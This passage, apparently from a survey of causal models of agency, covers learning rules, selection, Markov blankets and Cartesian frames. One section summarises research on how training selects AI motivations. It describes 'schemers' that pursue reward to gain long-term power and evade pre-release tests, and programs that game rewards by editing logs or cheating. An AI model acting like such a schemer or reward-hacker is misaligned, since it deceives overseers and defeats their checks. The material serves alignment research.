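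If someone swaps the payoffs of the two levers before the program starts, the expected change in p has the opposite sign, and p goes from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.40. The arrow Ũ → X̃ in a mechanised graph represents this dependence. Setting α to zero once p has reached 0.60 freezes p, which removes the arrow from payoffs to policy. If someone then swaps the payoffs, the program still pulls the left lever 60 per cent of the time, and its average winnings fall from 0.6 to 0.5 coins per round.

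More exactly, the freeze has removed the arrow from later payoffs. The earlier payoffs still explain why p is 0.60 and not 0.40. A mechanised graph with a single variable for the payoff rule can't represent this difference, but a dynamic graph can if it has separate variables for the rule before and after the freeze. People who disagree about whether a frozen policy is an agent can still agree on this graph.

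### The same equation in natural selection

Suppose that a population contains two types of animal, whose numbers grow at rates of 0.8 and 0.3. If p is the share of the faster-growing type, the average growth rate is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p). A type's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its own growth rate and the average:

dp/dt = p[0.8 − 0.8p − 0.3(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(0.5)

This is the *replicator equation*, a standard model of natural selection. It is also the expected change under Cross's rule, with α as the length of a time step. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that when several learners using Cross's rule play a game with each other, they also follow the replicator equation more and more closely over any fixed period as the steps become smaller and more frequent.

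The policy that adapts is the population's mix of types, and the individual animals don't learn. The arrow from payoffs to policy comes from differences in how fast the types multiply. The terms p and (1 − p) measure the variation available for selection. If every animal belongs to the slower type, p is zero and stays there because no animals of the faster type exist to reproduce, just as the gambling program can't learn from a lever it never pulls.

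Both p = 0 and p = 1 are therefore equilibria. Under the replicator equation, even a tiny share of the better type grows, so the population moves away from p = 0. Cross's rule is less reliable when α is large. A few early coins from the right lever can lower p so much that the program never wins from the left lever again. With α = 0.4 and p starting at 0.5, there is about a 4 per cent chance that every coin the program ever wins comes from the worse lever. Börgers and Sarin's result doesn't rule this out because it applies to a fixed period and small steps.

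### Taking the time steps out again

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show how to convert a dynamic graph of this kind into a mechanised graph. They start with two rounds of a gambling machine, giving each round its own policy and payoff rule. They then remove the first round's lever and payoff, replacing each path through them with a direct arrow. For example, the path from the first payoff rule through the first payoff to the second policy becomes the arrow Ũ₁ → X̃₂.

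Next, they merge the two payoff rules into one variable and the two policies into another. Observing the merged policy means observing the second policy, while intervening on it means setting both. The final graph has the arrows X → U and Ũ → X̃, plus an arrow from each mechanism to its own object-level variable. The arrow into the policy now seems to run backwards because Ũ stands for both the payoff rule the policy was learned under and the one that will determine its next payoff.

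Two rounds are enough to produce the arrow but not an adapted policy, since p averages 0.55 after one round of learning. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis (Ånestrand, 2024), works out how to describe the system once learning has finished.

Ånestrand starts from a dynamic graph with *update edges*, which are arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm treats such arrows as errors. Ånestrand allows an update edge only if the object-level variable affects the mechanism at every later time step. A coin from the left lever meets this condition because it changes p permanently. If an event influenced only the next action, he would draw an ordinary arrow to that action. Mechanisms without update edges must stay constant.

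The next step, *temporal abstraction*, keeps only the states in which the system could remain. Ånestrand picks an arbitrary late time T and requires that every mechanism with update edges has stopped changing by then. The object-level variables must also keep the same probability distribution and the same dependencies on one another from one step to the next. He calls a combination of mechanisms that meets these requirements a *stationary outcome*. An arrow from one mechanism to another now means that the first affects which values of the second can occur in a stationary outcome.

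For the gambling machine, temporal abstraction gives the same graph as Kenton and colleagues' appendix, but only because Ånestrand assumes a learner whose sole stable state is the best policy. Cross's rule shows why he needs this assumption. Under that rule, p = 0 and p = 1 are both stationary outcomes whatever the levers pay. Swapping the payoffs changes only the probabilities of these outcomes, and the abstracted model doesn't include those probabilities. Strict temporal abstraction would therefore delete the arrow from payoffs to policy, even though the learner usually adapts.

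### When a policy and its surroundings settle together

Temporal abstraction can also produce arrows in both directions between mechanisms. Ånestrand's main example uses abstract binary variables, but one version of it can be pictured as two rooms, red and blue, with probabilities chosen from those his model allows. In each round, a program either stays in its room or leaves for the other. In the red room, staying earns a reward with probability 0.4 and leaving with probability 0.1. The blue room offers the same chances, plus a further probability of 0.5 that the program gets whatever it got last time, reward or no reward.

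The program has a separate probability of staying for each room. If the program receives a reward, the probability of the action it just took rises by 0.05. If it receives no reward, that probability falls by 0.05. Once the probability for a room reaches 0 or 1, the program stops learning about that room.

If the program first becomes certain to stay in the red room, then the next time it is there, it stays for good and learns nothing more about the blue room. If it first becomes certain to stay in the blue room, the reverse happens. In the red room it earns a reward in 40 per cent of rounds. In the blue room its long-run reward rate x satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.4, so x is 80 per cent. The abstracted graph has arrows both ways between the policy and the long-run distribution over rooms, because the policy determines where the program ends up and the time it spends in each room determines which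 part of the policy it learns.

Ånestrand optimistically assumes that, apart from a small chance of error, the update rule finds the better action in each room. In the red room, the average update moves the probability of staying towards 0.8, not 1, and only random fluctuations move it from there to 1. If staying and leaving gave almost equal rewards, the average update would move the probability towards one half, and the program would be nearly as likely to settle on the worse action as on the better one.

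Removing the earlier rounds also creates a problem with interventions. Suppose a program that tries to stay in its room ends up in the other one a quarter of the time, so it visits both rooms and learns to stay in both. The probability of a reward is 0.72 if we see the program in the blue room, but 0.68 if we put it there ourselves. A program we find in the blue room was probably there in the previous round too. Rewards are more common in that room, and a reward from the previous round may repeat. If we put the program there, we learn nothing about the previous round. The abstracted graph no longer contains that round, so Ånestrand replaces it with a hidden common cause of the room and the reward.

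He describes the dependence between the policy and the long-run distribution as logical, not causal. Nobody can set the distribution to a value that the policy and the rooms rule out while holding both fixed. He concludes that the abstracted model doesn't itself represent anything in the physical universe, and suggests that the same might be true of causal influence diagrams. That conclusion is too strong for the gambling machine, where one can still change the payoffs, let the program learn, and look at the resulting policy. But it is a good reason not to assume that an experimenter could test every arrow between mechanisms separately.

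### Copying winners and looking only at winners

People use "selection" to mean two things, and only one of them is represented by an arrow from payoffs to policies. Suppose a casino has a thousand gamblers, 500 who always pull the left lever and 500 who always pull the right. After one round, about 400 of the left-lever gamblers and 150 of the right-lever gamblers have won.

A journalist interviews only the winners and finds that 73 per cent of them pull the left lever. If the casino had swapped the payoffs, she would have found that 73 per cent pull the right lever. No gambler has changed policy, although her interviews make the gamblers' policies seem to adapt to the machine. In the next round, the thousand gamblers will again win about 550 coins.

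In the causal graph for one gambler, the lever she pulls and the payoff rule both affect her payoff, which determines whether the journalist interviews her. The payoff is a collider, and the interview is its descendant. Conditioning on the interview therefore makes the gambler's policy and the payoff rule dependent, although neither affects the other. The dependence disappears if the journalist interviews everyone.

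Now suppose that the casino replaces the 450 losers with new players who copy the winners' policies in the same proportions. Then 73 per cent of all thousand players pull the left lever, the same share as among the winners, and the next round pays out about 664 coins. The payoffs have changed the mix of policies, so a dynamic graph needs an arrow from the payoffs in one round to the mix in the next.

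If the casino throws out the losers without replacing them, the mix of policies in the room changes even though no gambler's own policy does. The arrow then belongs in a graph whose variable is the mix, not one person's policy. Selection pressure means that which policies persist or spread depends on their consequences. This dependence is causal in both casinos, whereas the journalist only has a biased sample.

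A modeller studying learning can make the journalist's mistake by discarding training runs that never settle down. She is then conditioning on an outcome that may depend on both the policy and the environment, and this may create some of the dependence she finds between them in the remaining runs.

### Which motivations training selects for

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use a graph of a selection process to ask what will drive the decisions of highly capable AI systems. In their model, selection acts on *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. Their examples include a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if the system would often act differently without it.

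They draw the graph for a coding program in training. A pattern leads to actions, which affect how many tests the program's code passes and the score a separate model gives that code. The reward is the sum of these two. A higher reward gives the pattern more influence over what the program does in deployment, when people use it for real work. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. The link from reward to later influence works like an update edge. The graph has no loop, because a pattern's actions in training and its influence in deployment are separate variables.

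We can predict how strongly training selects for a pattern from the actions the pattern would choose and how much those actions increase the pattern's influence in deployment. Training can strengthen a motive even if the motive's object doesn't lead to influence. Suppose that a program's motive is to get a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the easiest way to do this is to pass the tests, training will strengthen the motive, because passing tests also raises the reward that training uses. Training won't strengthen the motive if the program can edit the log file directly.

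According to Mallen and Shlegeris, motivations of three kinds can reach the highest possible fitness in this graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want one of its close causes, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power, and pursue reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, whose combined effect is to maximise reward.

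Schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges would all behave the same way in training, so they can't be distinguished by their rewards, but they could behave very differently in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that in deployment a schemer would try to gain power and a fitness-seeker would keep following whatever selects for it locally, while a kludge's behaviour would depend on its parts. The motives that developers intended, such as following instructions, do not have the highest fitness if breaking an instruction sometimes earns more reward.

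The graph therefore yields a list of candidates, and Mallen and Shlegeris use other considerations to choose among them. Many possible long-term goals would make a program a schemer, which counts in favour of schemers, but reasoning about distant goals takes time, which counts against them. They liken these considerations to a Bayesian prior and selection to the evidence. They also don't expect selection to fully determine the result, since many current models finish training without discovering ways of cheating that would have raised their reward. The gambling program has the same limitation when p is zero.

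Developers add another stage of selection when they test a program before release. They can offer it a high reward for doing something harmful and make clear that the offer is genuine. A program that cares only about reward will accept, even if the developers then try to train the tendency away, whereas a schemer, which wants to reach deployment, has a reason to refuse. Such tests lower the fitness of simple reward-seekers but can leave competent schemers in place if the developers cannot recognise them another way.

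Mallen and Shlegeris argue from incentives rather than from an experiment, and their main simplification is to represent training by a single typical episode. They acknowledge that this fails if each update depends heavily on the patterns already present. For example, a program that developers caught cheating early in training might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. The same dependence appears in the two rooms, where what the program learns first determines what it can learn later. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which might matter most.

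### An outer loop that brings out an incentive

Experiments suggest that the learning process affects which consequences a policy responds to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied programs that can change the data they later receive. For example, a news site's recommendation program could improve its predictions by learning more about its readers or by driving away those who are hard to predict. An incentive is *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not come to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is *revealed*.

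In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, in each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, then y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round, and otherwise y₁ will have variance σ². A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces the expected loss in the next round by σ². This lowers the total expected loss if σ² is greater than 0.25, but the designers want the program to ignore this opportunity.

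Ordinary training by gradient descent passes this test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce that prediction's own current error. The error in y₁ doesn't affect how training adjusts the prediction for y₂, so the prediction for y₂ goes to zero and the incentive stays hidden.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains several programs at once. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of them with copies of programs from the best-performing fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It ranks programs only by their loss on the last step, so nothing in the criterion explicitly rewards looking ahead. But a program that predicts more than 0.5 for y₂ on the last step probably did so on the step before as well, which makes y₁ easy to predict on the last step. The outer loop therefore tends to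 copy that program. With the outer loop, many programs failed the test.

The outer loop is natural selection by copying within a training run. It adds a causal path from the loss on y₁ to the parameter that predicts y₂, without changing the loss function or the program's task. A causal influence diagram with the prediction as its decision and the loss as its utility would look the same with and without the outer loop, which is a strong argument for including the learning process in the graph.

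The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round, so a program that maximizes only its present reward should always defect. Ordinary learners did so, but adding population-based training could make them cooperate. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, also sometimes failed to defect, even without this outer loop. A program that has been cooperating gets good results when it cooperates again, partly because it cooperated in the previous round. It then attributes the effect of the previous action to the present one, much as the program that imitated an expert wrongly treated its own choices as evidence.

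In a simulated news service, the outer loop made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. This shows that the choice of training method can make the effect larger. The result doesn't show how often real services change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would do this.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment. If a program sacrifices accuracy to make the next round easier, another program gets the benefit, because the first has moved to a different copy. This breaks the path from a program's earlier predictions to its own later loss. The remedy worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation, and the researchers conclude that other remedies are needed.

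### The price of putting learning in the graph

A hundred rounds of the gambling machine require 301 variables (a hundred levers, a hundred payoffs, a hundred policies and one payoff rule), while the mechanised graph has only four. The modeller also has to know how the agent learns, which is easy if the agent follows Cross's rule but much harder if it is a person or a large neural network. Ånestrand hopes that the causal structure will still be informative when nobody can calculate the stationary outcomes.

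Temporal abstraction makes the graph small again, but it can leave several possible equilibria. For the program in the two rooms, it gives a set of possible reward rates that includes 40 per cent and 80 per cent. Ånestrand leaves it to future work to assign probabilities to such outcomes. Until then, anyone who needs those probabilities has to go back to the dynamic graph and the program's starting point.

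There may also be no equilibrium that learning reaches. Suppose that two players of matching pennies adapt according to the replicator equation, with one point for each win. The player who wants the coins to match shows heads with probability p, and the other shows heads with probability q. Their policies change as follows:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant along these paths. If p and q both start at one half, they stay there. If they start anywhere else strictly between 0 and 1, they circle that point forever, as predator and prey populations do in the Lotka–Volterra model. Each policy keeps changing in response to the other, so there is no converged policy for temporal abstraction to keep.

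Ånestrand's solution is to reclassify a mechanism that never settles as an object-level variable, which makes it part of the environment. The number of agents in a system then depends on which learners happen to converge. He accepts this because he thinks something that changes too quickly can't be pursuing a consistent goal, although each player in matching pennies pursues the same goal throughout while changing strategy. A policy that drifts only slightly is close enough to stationary for the abstraction to be useful. But a person who often changes her mind drastically would count as part of the environment, which Ånestrand admits might feel unfair to her.

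## The agent as a region marked off within one closed system

The fourth way of representing an agent starts with a graph of a closed system in which no variable is marked as an agent, an observation or an action, whereas Ånestrand's graphs have variables marked as policies before the analysis begins. The modeller then picks out a region of the graph and calls it the agent. In a complete graph of Emmy's world, that region might end at her skin or at her skull, or it might include the notebook in her pocket. Proposals of this kind differ on what determines the boundary and on whether a different boundary would be just as good.

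### Markov blankets

The usual tool for marking off a region is the *Markov blanket*, which Pearl introduced in the 1980s. A Markov blanket of a set of variables is a second set that makes the first independent of everything else in the graph, once we know the values in the second. In an acyclic graph, the region's parents, its children and the children's other parents always form a blanket. The other parents have to be in it because each child is a collider. Writing μ for the states inside, η for the states outside and b for the blanket, we have

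p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

Consider the dynamic graph of the perception-action loop, with the agent's memories M₁, M₂, … as the inside and the states of the world W₁, W₂, … as the outside. The memories' parents are the observations, their children are the actions, and each action has no parent except a memory. The blanket is therefore the whole record of observations and actions. The joint distribution confirms this:

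[∏ₜ P(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · P(oₜ | wₜ)] · [∏ₜ P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ) · P(aₜ | mₜ)]

Once we fix the observations and actions, the first bracket contains only the world's states and the second only the memories.

The observation and action of a single moment do not form a blanket. Suppose a woman has left her oven on and is now reading in bed. We can learn nothing about the oven from the page she sees or from her turning it, but we could learn a lot from her memory of switching the oven on. Her memory and the oven's state both result from her switching it on an hour ago, so only a blanket that includes past observations and actions can screen one off from the other.

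### Blankets as the borders of living things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to say what an organism is. According to his *free energy principle*, living systems persist by minimising variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly a system's internal model accounts for what it senses. To apply the principle, one has to say which states are internal. Friston's school divides the blanket into sensory states and active states. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines these by missing arrows: internal states do not cause sensory states, and external states do not cause active states. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples. Sense receptors and muscles separate a brain from its surroundings, and a membrane and actin filaments separate the inside of a bacterium from the outside.

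These conditions are easy to meet. In a row of seven falling dominoes, the third and fifth form a Markov blanket around the fourth. The third is a sensory state because the fourth does not push it, and the fifth is an active state because none of the outer dominoes pushes it directly. Since nobody would call the fourth domino an agent, the example shows that a blanket alone doesn't make a region an agent. It is not a counterexample to the free energy principle, which also requires a system to stay in a steady state far from equilibrium, as falling dominoes do not. *Beyond representations* attributes the formalism's wide reach to the construction itself, since any system with the right kind of random dynamics and steady state has a blanket under certain conditions.

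Writers in this school disagree about what sets the agent's boundary. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* says we use the blanket to "stipulatively individuate" a system, so the modeller draws the boundary. In *Multiscale integration*, a cell assembles its own boundary, and its blanket is its outer membrane. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* calls the boundaries "essentially relative and variable" and describes blankets within blankets almost without end. *The fetus/infant* still uses this nested picture, applying it to mothers and babies. It gives blankets to cells, organs and whole organisms, and also treats the blanket as the boundary of the self.

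*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues) argues that this literature mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the system being modeled. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a property of nodes in a network that someone drew as a model. The paper calls this a *Pearl blanket*, and reserves the name *Friston blanket* for a physical border between an organism and its surroundings. The success of Pearl blankets in data analysis is not evidence for Friston blankets.

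Suppose a biologist draws a graph of a bacterium in which the receptors and flagella form a Markov blanket that separates the chemistry inside from the nutrients outside. If she adds temperature, which affects both the chemistry and the nutrients, the separation fails unless she also puts temperature in the blanket. Adding a variable has changed the blanket even though the membrane is the same.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's followers can keep the statistical concept, which is harmless but doesn't determine where minds or organisms end, or add premises about which models match reality and in what sense. If they add the premises, their philosophical conclusions depend on those premises rather than on the mathematics. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), one of 35 commentaries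 on the paper, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz accept that it is helpful to distinguish treating blankets as tools from treating them as real, but they object to making the distinction sharp because they see a continuum between the two.

Causal graphs give some support to the idea of a continuum. If a causal graph tested by experiment has no arrow from one variable to another, then changing the first while holding the others fixed does not change the second. That is a fact about the bacterium, whereas a missing arrow in a graph fitted to observations may reflect only the choice of model. The causal graph still depends on the choice of variables, and it does not explain why this blanket, out of the many in the graph, should be the one that belongs to an agent.

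### A boundary through a history

The oven example is a reason to draw the boundary through a whole history instead of at a single moment. Wentworth (2022) reaches the same view in *Against Time in Agent Models*, starting from how programmers think about parallel computing.

Suppose two processes share a database entry, which is "foo", and a cache, which is a quick-access copy of the entry. Process 1 changes the entry to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Process 2 reads the entry and then writes what it read to the cache. If process 2 reads "foo" before process 1 makes either change, and writes to the cache after process 1 has made both, the database ends up with "bar" and the cache with "foo".

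The steps within each process have a fixed order, but steps in different processes have no set order relative to each other. Process 2's read may come before or after either of process 1's steps. We can't put the read on a shared timeline by calling it simultaneous with both steps, because process 1's steps happen one after the other. We can instead draw an acyclic graph in which an arrow means that one step comes before another, and many pairs of steps have no order.

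Brains and environments also consist of many parts working at once. Wentworth therefore models the two together as one acyclic graph of small computations and calls a chunk of that graph the agent. The interface between the agent and the rest is a Markov blanket, which he calls a "not-quite-right" answer but a good place to start. In the discussion below the post, a reader asked how to draw a boundary around the "smart accounts" on a prediction market, the accounts that the market is supposed to move money to. Wentworth replied that ordinary Markov blankets should work, and that the hard part is working out which one to use. The graph therefore contains many possible boundaries, and we still need some other reason to prefer one of them.

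Another reader, Leon Lang, objected that a graph of this kind may not be a causal model. In a causal model, each variable has the same parents on every run, and its noise is independent of everything else. In the database, process 2's read depends on process 1's write only if the write happened first. If an agent and its environment can read each other's writes in a changing order, it is hard to find a set of nodes that screens one off from the other. Lang later added that he had probably misunderstood, and that Wentworth seems to intend a causal model with fixed dependencies but doesn't explain how to build it.

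One way to build the graph is to add the order of events as a variable. Process 2's read then has three parents (the old entry, the new entry and the order), and the graph stays the same from run to run, but the blanket gets larger. If the order affects what happens on both sides of the boundary, the blanket has to include it, along with everything that either side might read.

A third reader gave an example in which even this fails. Two programs start with X and Y both at 0. One writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the other writes 1 to Y and then reads X. Whatever the order of the four operations, the last is a read that comes after both writes, so at least one program should read a 1. But on some processors both can read a 0, because a write consists of smaller steps. A graph with one node for each read and write is too coarse to represent this.

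### A boundary that exists only from a distance

An exact boundary is harder to find in a finer graph, because at the level of molecules, everything near Emmy's skin pushes on everything else. Another approach is to draw the boundary only in a coarser graph.

Suppose a computer plays chess against a woman in another city. Her next move depends on the computer's last move but hardly at all on the voltages in its transistors, because noise in the cables and the air wipes out any trace of them. The computer's move summarizes everything about its inner state that matters far away, and her move summarizes everything on her side that matters to the computer. On this approach, these summaries are the agent's actions and observations, respectively. Given both, the details of the two sides are approximately independent.

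An observation here is a summary of what is outside the agent, rather than the signal the agent receives. If the connection garbles the opponent's move, the computer is wrong about its own observation. It matters little exactly where the boundary is drawn on the incoming side. A person might begin at the eye or at the optic nerve, since both carry nearly the same information about distant things.

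The boundary fails when details that the summary leaves out affect something outside the machine. If an engineer next to the machine picks up its electrical signals with an antenna, for example, what he does next depends on voltages that aren't in the summary. So whether the chess computer has a clean boundary depends partly on who else is in the graph and how closely they observe the computer.

### Options in a table

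Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* do without arrows altogether. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair. If the sets are small, we can write the frame as a table. In his main example, the agent takes an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is rain or sun:

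| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| no umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The agent chooses a row and the environment chooses a column. Let S be any set of possible worlds, such as the two in which it rains. The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside it. If the agent can do both, S is *controllable*. In this table the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but not whether it rains, since every row contains one rainy world and one sunny world.

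S is *observable* if the agent can make any choice conditional on S. This means that for any two rows, there must be a row that matches the first wherever its own entry is in S and the second wherever its own entry is outside S. In the table, no row contains both "umbrella in rain" and "no umbrella in sun", so the agent can't follow the rule "take the umbrella if it rains, and otherwise don't", and therefore can't observe the rain.

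Now add that row, "umbrella if and only if it rains". This seems to be enough, since the agent can now respond to the weather, but the rain is still not observable. The definition covers every pair of rows in either order, so the agent must also be able to leave the umbrella at home in rain and take it in sunshine. That requires a fourth row:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
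| no umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| umbrella if and only if rain | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| umbrella if and only if sun | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

With all four rows, the rain is observable, and the agent can now also control whether its umbrella matches the weather. With three rows, it could ensure a match but not prevent one.

In a causal graph with an arrow from the weather to the umbrella, the umbrella's equation can be any of the four functions from {rain, sun} to {umbrella, no umbrella}. Each of the four rows is a soft intervention that supplies one of these functions. The three-row table describes someone who sees the weather perfectly but is unable to choose to carry an umbrella only in sunshine. Under Garrabrant's definition, which concerns what an agent can make its choices depend on, she observes the rain only in part, though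 most people would say that she observes it.

No set S of possible worlds can be both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose S is observable and some column contains a world inside S and a world outside it. Take a row that leads outside S in that column and a row that leads inside. Because S is observable, some row must follow the rule "if S, do as the outside row does; if not S, do as the inside row does". In this column, that row leads outside S if it leads inside, and inside if it leads outside, which is impossible. So if S is observable, each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But if S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside, so every column contains a world inside S and a world outside it.

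Extreme cases give odd results. A bystander with a single option can observe everything, because it has no choices to condition on what it observes. An agent that fully determines the world can observe only what is true in every world or in none. Garrabrant also adds a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, in which every row leads to the same world. The agent then controls nothing, since it can't prevent the meteor. But the meteor is observable, even though nobody is alive to see it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts these results because the closest thing to an input in this theory is whatever an agent can condition its choices on.

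*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats each frame as one of many ways to draw the line between agent and environment over the same set of possible worlds. A corporation can be a single agent in one frame, while in another its sales department is the agent and the rest of the firm is part of the environment. A person who has made a promise is a *subagent* of the person she was before, with fewer options.

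We can also change the level of description. Suppose we care only about whether the agent gets wet, which happens only when it rains and the agent has no umbrella. In the four-row table, "umbrella" and "umbrella if and only if rain" now both have the entries dry in rain and dry in sun, and the other two rows both have wet in rain and dry in sun. Garrabrant and colleagues count rows with the same entries as the same option, so the agent now has only two options. It controls nothing at this level, because it can ensure that it stays dry but can't get wet in sunshine.

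However, the table doesn't determine which side is the agent. If we swap its rows and columns, we get another frame, in which the weather chooses between rain and sun. The theory also assumes that an agent can freely choose any of its rows. Each frame therefore puts the agent outside its environment, as the do-operator does, although we can switch between frames. If Emmy wonders which row she will choose, she can't find the answer in her own frame, because it lists what she could do but not what makes her do it.

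### Systems that head for a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* as a physically closed system that contains both the thing doing the optimising and the thing being optimised, without dividing the two. The system tends to evolve towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Examples include a team of people building a house and a computer solving an optimisation problem.

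The slow room with the heater also fits. In steady weather it settles at the same temperature from any starting point, and it returns there if someone briefly opens a window. A gas spreading through a box does not fit, because the target must be small and almost all arrangements of the molecules are spread out.

But the definition doesn't identify the agent, or even establish that there is one. Without the heater, the same room still settles at a fixed temperature, so it is an optimising system too. Dovetail, a group working on the foundations of agency, treats agents as a special kind of optimisation process, distinct from ones like a ball rolling into a valley. To use that idea, we need to know what distinguishes agents from other optimisation processes.

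We can't identify which parts belong to the agent by removing parts to see which one is responsible for the target. Without the heater, the room settles at a different temperature, but the same happens if we remove the thermometer or cut the power line.

A companion essay, *Feedback is central to agency*, describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, so that the whole system evolves towards a target. A car that steers away from vehicles it detects fits this description, as does one that simulates many possible plans and follows the best, but a car that follows a fixed list of turns does not. A tree also fits, although it has no plans as far as anyone knows, because it grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost branches, and shifts its roots when its water supply moves.

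Feedback alone doesn't distinguish the heater from the room, because each affects the other. The essay's further condition, that the device should work in a wide variety of environments, does distinguish them. If we move the heater to a colder valley, it will still remove four fifths of the deviation that the weather causes. If we keep the room and connect it to another device, the temperature may end up anywhere. By this criterion, the agent is the part that keeps its target when we move it to a new environment. The heater meets the criterion, although its thermostat fails the adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues propose.

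### Predicting the agent, the environment or both

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with an agreed boundary, and agreed observations and actions that cross it, there are three different things to predict. An environment model predicts the observations that would follow from any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts the actions that would follow from any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment will actually produce together. In each case, the smallest exact model treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions.

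We can picture their example as a coin under a cup. In each round, the agent either tosses the coin again or leaves it alone, and then a sensor reports which side is up. Suppose the sensor is wrong 20 per cent of the time. After one report of heads, the probability of heads is 0.8. If the agent leaves the coin alone and the next report is also heads, the probability rises to 16/17, and after a third such report it is 64/65. Each further report of heads changes the probability, and so changes the prediction for the next report. An environment model has to cover an agent that never tosses the coin again, so it needs infinitely many states.

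Suppose a simple controller chooses the actions. After each toss, it leaves the coin alone once or twice and then tosses again. At most three reports follow each toss before the next, so only finitely many probabilities occur. The controller has three memory states, and the joint model is also finite.

The joint model is smaller because it leaves out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines an environment model restricted to the interactions that can occur. In general, it does not determine the unrestricted model. So someone who has learned to predict a closed system perfectly by watching it may still not know what would happen if the agent left the coin alone a hundred times. This illustrates Pearl's remark that interventions disappear from a model of the whole universe. One could work out the answer from a structural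 causal model of the same system, because its equations also cover actions that never happen, but watching the system run does not reveal those equations.

Baltieri and colleagues take the interface as given. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, try to find the divisions inside one large model. Their modules are *transducers*, devices that use a memory to turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. A model of a robot on a grid, for example, can have one module for horizontal position and another for vertical, because a command to go left doesn't affect the vertical position. They measure whether a proposed module could produce its outputs without using inputs that haven't arrived yet. If it couldn't, the modeller has grouped the variables incorrectly or reversed the direction of influence.

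Of the approaches here, this one comes closest to deriving the boundaries from the system itself. But Boyd and colleagues restrict the method to networks in which a module's past outputs never affect its future inputs, and leave circuits with feedback for later work. An agent acting on its environment has this kind of feedback.

### A boundary between levels

All of these lines separate parts of a system that sit side by side. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) instead draw a line between a system's detailed states and a coarser description of them. They want to explain how an act can begin with the agent. Tracing a movement back through the muscles, motor neurons and motor cortex gives no obvious place to stop, and a loop of causes has no starting point either. They propose that an act begins when something at the coarse level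 changes the detailed states.

A coarse description normally can't change unless the details it summarizes also change. The average speed of the molecules in a gas is a function of their individual speeds, so changing it requires changing the speed of at least one molecule. Intervening on the average therefore means intervening on the molecules, and it makes little sense to call one the cause of the other.

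Ohmura and colleagues address this by using several coarse descriptions at once and a sequence that selects how to combine them. Suppose a controller can regulate either the average temperature of a house or the temperature difference between its two floors. Both quantities are functions of the room temperatures, but the choice of which one to regulate is not, so that choice can change according to its own law. When it changes, feedback adjusts the room temperatures to meet the new target. They identify the role of the "I" with the process that selects the target.

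The selection is independent of the rooms, but in a real house it would have to be stored in a switch or a memory chip. If the lower level includes the switch or chip, the selection is a function of the lower level. Only an ordinary arrow from one physical part to others remains, and the boundary between levels becomes a boundary between a controller and the things it controls. Ohmura and colleagues say that they are not explaining how a system separates itself from its environment, and that their account of how acts begin assumes this distinction.

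### The Cartesian cut in language-model agents

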